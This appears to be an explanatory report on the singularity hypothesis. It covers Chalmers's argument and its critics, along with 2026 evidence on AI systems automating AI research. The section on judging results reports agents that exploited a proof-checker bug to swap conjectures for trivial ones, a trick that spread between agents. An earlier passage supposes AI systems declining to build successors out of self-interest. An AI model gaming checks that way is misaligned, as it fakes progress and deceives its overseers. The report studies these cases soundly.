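# The technological singularity as a conditional scenario: what follows if the barriers to superhuman AI are overcome

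## What the singularity hypothesis claims, and what it leaves open

The technological singularity is a possible future event in which machine intelligence rapidly rises far beyond the human level. The hypothesis is that if people build artificial intelligence (AI) that can improve AI, and nothing stops the process, each system will help produce a better successor, and machine ability will soon pass human ability by a wide margin. Debate about the hypothesis often mixes the question of whether anybody will build such AI with the question of what would follow if somebody did.

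### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

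Good left the repetition implicit, but Ord (2026) describes it explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One AI system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The systems' abilities improve along the way, including their ability to do AI research, so each system should be a better builder than its predecessor. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

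The word "singularity" comes from a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the word in a 1983 opinion article and made it widely known with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. The essay predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, but himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, because it would drive progress faster than people can and create still greater intellects on a still shorter timescale.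 He listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, he describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this expectation on a "law of accelerating returns", under which technological change continues biological evolution and keeps speeding up. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the year 2000's pace. He expects people to merge with their machines, whereas Good expected machines to surpass people.

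### Four meanings of one word

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating several distinct ideas under the name "singularity", and he separated three of them. A fourth idea with the same name comes from mathematics.

Good's idea of an *intelligence explosion* is that intelligence produces technology, and once technology can raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In Yudkowsky's strong version, which borrows from nuclear physics, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each set off only 0.9 of another, the process would die out, because the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to only ten improvements.

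Vinge described the singularity as a point past which prediction fails, where "our models must be discarded". The reasoning is that nobody can predict what a much more intelligent being will do without being equally intelligent, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's next move without playing at its level. How far this holds is discussed in the section on consequences.

*Steady accelerating change.* Kurzweil argues that technology follows smooth, mostly exponential curves, and that a forecaster can predict dates from them. But an exponential curve has no special point. The position of the "knee", where Kurzweil says growth turns explosive, depends on the scale of the graph. He also grants that the growth rates "will still be finite".

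In mathematics, a singularity occurs when a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, which this report calls "singular growth". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes an early argument by Yudkowsky that shows how this could happen. Suppose that AI systems design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double computing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would cut the series short. Ord, who studies such equations, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity.

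Yudkowsky's three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. Extending today's hardware trends past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 means predicting what is unpredictable on the horizon view. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken it over, which contradicts Good's argument. A long record of smooth progress in chips is therefore evidence for Kurzweil's thesis but rather weak evidence for or against Good's.

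Chalmers takes Good's mechanism as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not anything goes to infinity. In his later reply to commentators, he describes it as a rapid increase to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) divides the vocabulary similarly, using "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism, "intelligence explosion" for the process, and "singularity" for the state at the end of it.

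### A conditional claim and a forecast

In 1965, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. He also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast was wrong. This did not refute his argument about what such a machine would do, because the argument could not be tested without one.

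A commuter makes the same kind of claim when she says that her drive to work will take an hour longer if the bridge closes. She can check this on a map, which shows that the next crossing is far upstream, without knowing whether or when the bridge will close. To forecast that she will be late on Monday, she also needs to know whether the bridge is likely to be closed that day. An engineer's report that the bridge is sound would be a good reason not to expect the delay, but no reason to doubt the map. A new ferry beside the bridge would make her conditional claim false, but it would not be evidence about whether the bridge will close.

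The singularity hypothesis starts from a condition: people have overcome the barriers to AI that can improve AI. Evidence on what AI systems can and cannot do in research bears on whether that condition can be met, while evidence on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, or how much computing hardware it takes to find them, bears on what would follow. Anyone who forecasts a singularity by this route has to support both the condition and the claim about what follows, so a critic can defeat the forecast by refuting either.

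If the barriers to superhuman AI never fell, superhuman intelligence could still arise by another path, such as the biological one on Vinge's list. Supporters of the hypothesis are making a claim about what the fall of the barriers would bring about, and that claim could be wrong even if nobody ever got to test it. This is a stronger claim than an "if" sentence makes in textbook logic, where the sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false. On that reading, the hypothesis would automatically be true if the barriers never fell.

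Vinge wrote that "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would defeat any ban. But he allowed that it might not be possible, and described the signs to look for in that case. Computers would become very powerful but never "wake up", and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design.

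Predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive have a poor record. Chalmers notes that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 article he later marked obsolete. As of December 2026, Vinge's window has not closed, and neither has the 2029 date for human-level AI that Kurzweil gives in *The Singularity is Nearer* and gave in earlier books. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he still took the argument about what would follow it seriously. Missed dates are a reason to distrust forecasters' confidence about whether and when the barriers to superhuman AI will be overcome, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen afterward.

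Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, treats the singularity as a conditional scenario in his book *The Technological Singularity* (2015). Penguin Random House says the book aims to investigate a range of scenarios without making predictions. According to Perkowitz's review, *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (2016), Shanahan nevertheless held that human-level AI would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligence, though he gave little reason to expect this within a present lifetime. He also left open whether superintelligent machines would be friendly or hostile, predictable or inscrutable, conscious or not. In an interview with Imperial College London, he argued that the stakes were high enough that people should start discussing the consequences even if human-level AI was decades away.

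### How developers make and improve an AI model

Whether the kind of loop Good imagined can run depends on what improving AI involves. A present-day AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of text. In later stages, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems, and training reinforces whatever led to success. A large training run can take three months or more.

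Developers can improve the next model by using more compute (computing hardware and the time it runs), by finding more or better training data, or by improving the algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and works. Better algorithms raise what economists of AI call algorithmic efficiency, which means the same ability takes less compute to reach. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. This is a reduction by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

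Better algorithms come largely from experiments. A researcher codes an idea, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. If the change helps, the team must find out whether it also helps in a much larger model. Training the next model, running experiments, and running finished models (called inference) therefore compete for the same machines. When AI systems do research, they use the inference share of compute. From here on, "AI research" covers ideas, code, experiments, data and training.

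In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, human researchers and AI systems together improve the algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms further. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, focus on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

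Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so loops like this are older than AI, and a loop does not guarantee runaway improvement. A 2026 survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, notes that even if a system is proven to get better at improving AI over a few generations, this does not imply sustained acceleration. The gains have to compound, and the time and resources each generation takes can prevent that.

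### Rival definitions of "intelligence explosion"

In September 2026 two groups of researchers published papers on this loop that define Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

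The two definitions differ widely. Suppose that AI progress became ten times faster, so that a year's worth took about five weeks, and that capability hit a ceiling after some months. Chan and colleagues could call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues could not, because nothing approaches infinity. A researcher can therefore consistently expect an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense while denying one in the mathematical sense.

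Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or compute. This is a weaker notion than explosive growth, since a slow rise in the growth rate from 3% a year to 4% and then 5% would qualify. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts a similar definition, a growth rate that keeps rising, and finds that in its model such growth always reaches infinity at a finite date. That result depends on the model's equations. Ord gives other equations in which growth speeds up forever but capability is still finite on every date.

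From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues define it, because the consequences for people depend on how much changes in how short a time, and a process that stops at a very high ceiling could matter as much as one with no ceiling. The definition is somewhat vague. Chan and colleagues concede that they have no precise test for when an intelligence explosion has begun, and "years of progress" assumes an agreed measure of progress, which the field does not yet have.

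## The argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

Good went from the first ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. "AI" in his usage means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes as follows:

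1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers deliberately defined the time spans loosely. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

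A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be one, as could a decision to stop building such systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, objected that the exception for defeaters makes it empty, since any claim holds unless something makes it fail. That would be fair if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, but Chalmers's definition is narrower. If superintelligence were impossible, no system would have the capacity to create it, so a premise would be false. The distinction is sometimes unclear, and Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity never existed.

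### Human-level AI

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation, a simulation of the brain detailed enough to approximate its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will in time be able to simulate those parts, which will result in AI. In his 2012 reply to critics, he gave "seat-of-the-pants" estimates of how long this might take. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

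Some philosophers deny that a computer could ever do what a brain does. Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that people could then build a machine that uses the same processes, since the argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. Others, such as John Searle, hold that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He sees little evidence that thought depends on something non-physical that nobody can copy, but he does not regard the matter as settled.

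His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. In one of the 26 commentaries that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published on the paper, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about the question would live on such a planet, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as signs of intelligence in animals like octopuses, which evolved it separately from humans. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the symposium, they concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable. Chalmers largely agreed, but because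 of the doubts he relied mainly on emulation to support the premise and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

### From AI to AI+

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. Machine learning is extendible because a developer can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Having children is not obviously extendible, since nobody knows how to reliably produce geniuses that way.

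Brain emulation is the method that best supports Chalmers's first premise, but it does not support his second. A better emulation copies the same brain more faithfully, and past a certain point it is no more intelligent. To fill this gap, Chalmers suggests that emulated brains, running fast and in large numbers, would help people find an extendible method. This suggestion is less important now because developers build their most capable systems by machine learning and keep improving its algorithms.

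The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted that any method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that this premise needs only a small, finite extension. "Small" somewhat understates the extension, because AI starts at the level of an average person and AI+ must surpass the most intelligent one. But anyone who thinks the method will stall before reaching AI+ would have to believe that the top of the human range marks a limit, either on intelligence itself or on people's ability to create it. It would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit. Chess programs surpassed average players and then world champions without stopping at either level.

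### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers supports the third premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. Humans build the first AI+, which exceeds them in intelligence by some amount. That system builds another that exceeds it by at least as much, and so on. Since every increase is at least as large as the first, enough of them will reach any level of intelligence, including AI++.

The proof depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's reasoning supports a weaker claim. If more intelligent machines are better designers, each machine can build one better than itself, but the improvement could be any size. The table below starts from a human level of 100 and compares a constant gain of 10% per generation with a gain that begins at 10% and halves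 each generation.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (humans) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes one hundred times the human level in the 49th generation. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, but none reaches 22% above the human level. If the gains shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence never levels off, but a hundredfold rise would take more than ten billion billion generations.

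McDermott pressed this point in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), calling the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the proof stipulates a minimum step, which rules out such a series. He is right about the logic, but someone who doubts that gains will hold up can instead doubt that the next machine in the series will ever exist. Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a similar objection from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a system might improve itself endlessly and still gain only a bounded amount. Walsh added that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it.

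Chalmers gives only brief evidence for proportionality. He expects that a 10% gain in ability would bring intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next gain well over 10%. He also suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

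In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can grant that gains were large then and still expect them to shrink later. Thorstad also notes that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. If Chalmers means design ability throughout, the example still fails, because Turing's machines had little or no ability to design anything.

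Chalmers can answer part of this, because he needs proportionality to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, which is 49 in the example above. But one case from the 1930s and 1940s is very weak evidence about 49 generations in a row, and the complaint about design ability remains unanswered. In 2012 Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed no commentator had focused on proportionality, and that the success of his arguments may largely depend on it. Igor Aleksander, who works on AI, seems to have come closest. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers's reply addresses Aleksander's other arguments, that human-level AI is far off and that designing it would take complete self-knowledge, but not this one.

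A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley put the difficulty another way. A superteacher is a teacher whom we train to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anybody would believe this, and Chalmers suggests three reasons why: it is unclear that anyone can train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the human brain limits how far the process can go. The third reason does not apply to AI, because developers can change the learner as well as the lessons. The second does apply unless somebody shows that AI design is different.

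### What could block an explosion

Chalmers classes some of the possible obstacles as structural. Intelligence might have a ceiling near the human level, people might be unable to build an AI more intelligent than themselves, or successive gains in intelligence might shrink. He considers shrinking gains the most serious of these. He also considers whether AI design could get stuck at a point where reaching a better design means first going through worse ones. He answers that a mind can be improved in enormously many directions, and that a designer who sees a better design some distance away can go straight to it.

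Other obstacles concern the correlation between abilities. Even if the ability to write programs kept amplifying itself, skill at science, diplomacy or war might not rise with it. Chalmers thinks the link may often be indirect, since a system that is very good at designing AI could design a skilled diplomat without being one itself.

The remaining obstacles are the defeaters. Some are situational, such as a disaster or a lack of energy. Others are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or AI+ systems may decline to create successors, either because they were designed that way or because they see a successor as a threat to their own interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle. When he raised a possible ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try one, because it would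 only make a foreign power more likely to build AI+ first.

### Is intelligence one measurable quantity?

Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++ and that intelligence is notoriously hard to measure. The published paper does define the three levels, but the definitions rely on a scale of intelligence that Chalmers assumes but does not construct. Chalmers admits that the meaning of "proportionate" depends on the scale. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

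He also offers a version that doesn't rely on a single quantity called intelligence. It requires an ability, G, that amplifies itself: systems with more G can build systems with proportionately more G. It also requires an ability that people care about, H, which rises whenever G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, both G and H will explode. This version still assumes proportionality, now for G, and whether H rises with G is a factual question.

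Psychologists have long studied a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the statistical claim that a single number typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests from the causal claim that a single mental capacity produces this pattern. The statistical claim can be true without the causal one, for instance if different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills.

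A single component explains more of the variation in test scores among AI models than among people. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but noted that the high share may also mean many benchmarks measure the same thing.

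A single capability score misses some differences between models. In Zhu's data, several factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark slightly better than a single index did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one capability score predicts most results well, but cites an analysis that found a second dimension, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Krakauer found that the general factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once developers began releasing models specialised for reasoning, though the 64% figure comes from only four models and is at most suggestive.

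These results favour Chalmers a little, since they show that many AI abilities have so far risen together. This is partly because newer models are better at everything; in Zhu's study, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a model can design a better successor, so the results are evidence about whether H would rise with G, but they don't show whether any G amplifies itself.

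### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews the debate and describes Chalmers as an influential defender of the explosion argument and Thorstad as a critic of its growth assumptions.

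Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth, lasting until machines exceed people as people exceed mice, is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He points out that fast growth is common but usually ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the curve to an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Thorstad gives three reasons to expect AI growth to slow too: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and physical resources run short. Later sections take up the empirical question of how strong these constraints are.

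He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. The other three cases do not have this problem, but they also depend on the choice of scale.

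Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than Chalmers's conclusion. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he treats as too slow for an intelligence explosion. He may well be right by the definition in the previous section, which requires years of progress to fit into months. But Chalmers's third premise allows decades, so a thousandfold increase in twenty years would easily satisfy it, provided that such an increase is enough for superintelligence.

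Kirk-Giannini and Davidson develop a reply along these lines in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments for it, and is much less vulnerable to the sceptics' objections. They also defend the strong version, using machine learning data and a mathematical model. If they are right about the weak version, most of the practical concern would remain even if Thorstad refuted the fastest scenarios.

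Chalmers has his own fallback argument, which does not need proportionality. Even if the design of minds soon reached its limit, AI+ systems could run very fast and in large numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and says it would be many levels beyond us. But adding copies may not help as much as adding people. In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, one reader objected that each new researcher brings different ideas and training, while every copy of an AI system is identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to take weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies of a talented engineer would raise output roughly in proportion to their number, but said that a company staffed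 entirely by her copies would share all her blind spots.

### How much the argument proves

The step from AI to AI+ is close to secure. It needs a method that people can improve somewhat further, and machine learning has been such a method for years. Rejecting the step means supposing that there is a barrier exactly where human ability ends, and nobody in this debate has given a good reason to expect one there. Defeaters could still prevent the step, and we can accept it without knowing when the first AI will arrive.

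The step from AI+ to AI++ is much less certain. Chalmers's induction is valid, so the doubt is about the proportionality thesis, which rests on an intuition about breakthroughs and one example that Thorstad has seriously weakened. But sceptics have not shown that the thesis is false. Evidence that gains shrink in other fields is a reason to expect the same in AI design, but the table shows that the outcome depends heavily on how fast they shrink. Even if each new mind were only slightly better than the last, the fallback argument from the speed and number of AI systems makes it plausible that AI+ would lead to something far more powerful than any human organisation.

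Good's premise does not justify his word "unquestionably." If a more intelligent machine is a better designer, then each machine could improve on itself, but it does not follow that the improvements stay large, that they come quickly, or that anybody chooses to make them. Ord's possible results of AI improving AI include cases in which progress only becomes some multiple faster and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out, all of which are compatible with Good's premise. Chalmers's argument does support his more modest claim that there is a prima facie case for an explosion, strong enough that people should take it very seriously.

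## The barriers to AI that can do AI research, and how far they have fallen

The singularity hypothesis is conditional on AI that can take over the work of AI researchers, so that a company could ask for a better model and get one without anybody stepping in. Such a system would have to finish long projects unsupervised, choose which problems to work on, judge results that no automatic test can check, learn on the job, and do all of this reliably. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at leading AI companies and ran many experiments, but people still set the direction and corrected a good deal of the work.

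### How much of the research AI systems already do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index of how much of the company's AI research its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "AI leads", a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research at this level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

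*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it the AI had done. Anthropic is therefore relying on its own model to assess its own model, and the share of tasks does not measure their importance. But lenient grading alone would not explain a rise from 1% to 26% in five months.

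Many of these tasks go to agents, AI systems that work through many steps using tools such as a code editor. 杨宸 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That is weaker evidence about research, because writing code is only one part of it. Anthropic also concedes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

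OpenAI published a similar account of its own work, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. The company had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by that month, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has met this goal, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its human researchers worked. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the human staff worked.

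### Long tasks without supervision

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours two years later.

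METR next found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could complete tasks that take people "at least" 16 hours, which was about as much as METR could measure without new tasks. In January 2026, METR had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 16-hour figure is therefore a lower bound, and it gives little indication of how much further the newest models can go.

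To replace researchers, AI systems would have to complete projects that last months. Twelve working weeks come to 480 hours, about five doublings beyond 16 hours. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months, so five doublings would take 15 months. They would take 20 months at Anthropic's estimate of four months per doubling, and almost three years at the older trend of seven. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI systems to be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

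This extrapolation assumes that a months-long project is just a longer software task. METR chose software because success is clear and agents can check their own work, and much research lacks both advantages. The difference shows in OpenAI's records, where more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully over roughly the first half of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been minor, but agents that need them are not yet working unsupervised.

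### Choosing which problems to work on

To do AI research, an AI system needs to be able to choose good projects, an ability researchers often call "research taste". It would overcome this barrier if its projects led to as much progress, over months, as those that leading researchers choose.

Anthropic tested a small part of research judgement, choosing the next step. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, the 64%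 figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between the two models is more informative, but it concerns single steps, not whole research programmes.

OpenAI's data suggest that people rarely hand over the larger decisions to AI agents. The company's agents did more of every kind of research activity in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People at OpenAI set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

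Many researchers expected this gap. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many ideas. A PhD student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data rather than what is exceptional.

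Anthropic replies that progress in AI rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, AI systems without much taste could still do most of the work. People would still be needed for the rest, and a later section discusses how much that would slow the whole process.

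### Judging results that have no automatic check

AI systems do best when a computer can score their work. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

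In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when it was trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result of this small test did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

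AI systems would have overcome this barrier if they could judge whether a result is sound and important without being given a score. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it an open problem how to evaluate AI's general ability quickly enough once it exceeds people's. They warn that without a solution, self-improvement could stall or go wrong. They describe a study in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. A research loop that relied on that checker would have recorded rapid progress even though there was none.

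*What Improves, Who Drives It* argues that bad feedback can lead a self-modifying system to make the wrong changes, and that these errors can build up from one round to the next.

### Learning on the job

A new employee can learn from a few failed experiments what works in a particular laboratory, and still remember it months later. A language model learns mainly during training, from vastly more text than any person reads. After training, it can take in only as much new information as fits into its context, the amount of text it can process at once. To match the employee, an AI system would have to keep getting better at a project over several months, from about as few examples as a person needs.

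Genewein and colleagues list learning beyond the context as a large open problem that many researchers are working on. Developers can give agents an external memory for storing lessons. This kind of learning has no standard measure comparable to METR's time horizon, so it is hard to quantify how far the barrier has fallen.

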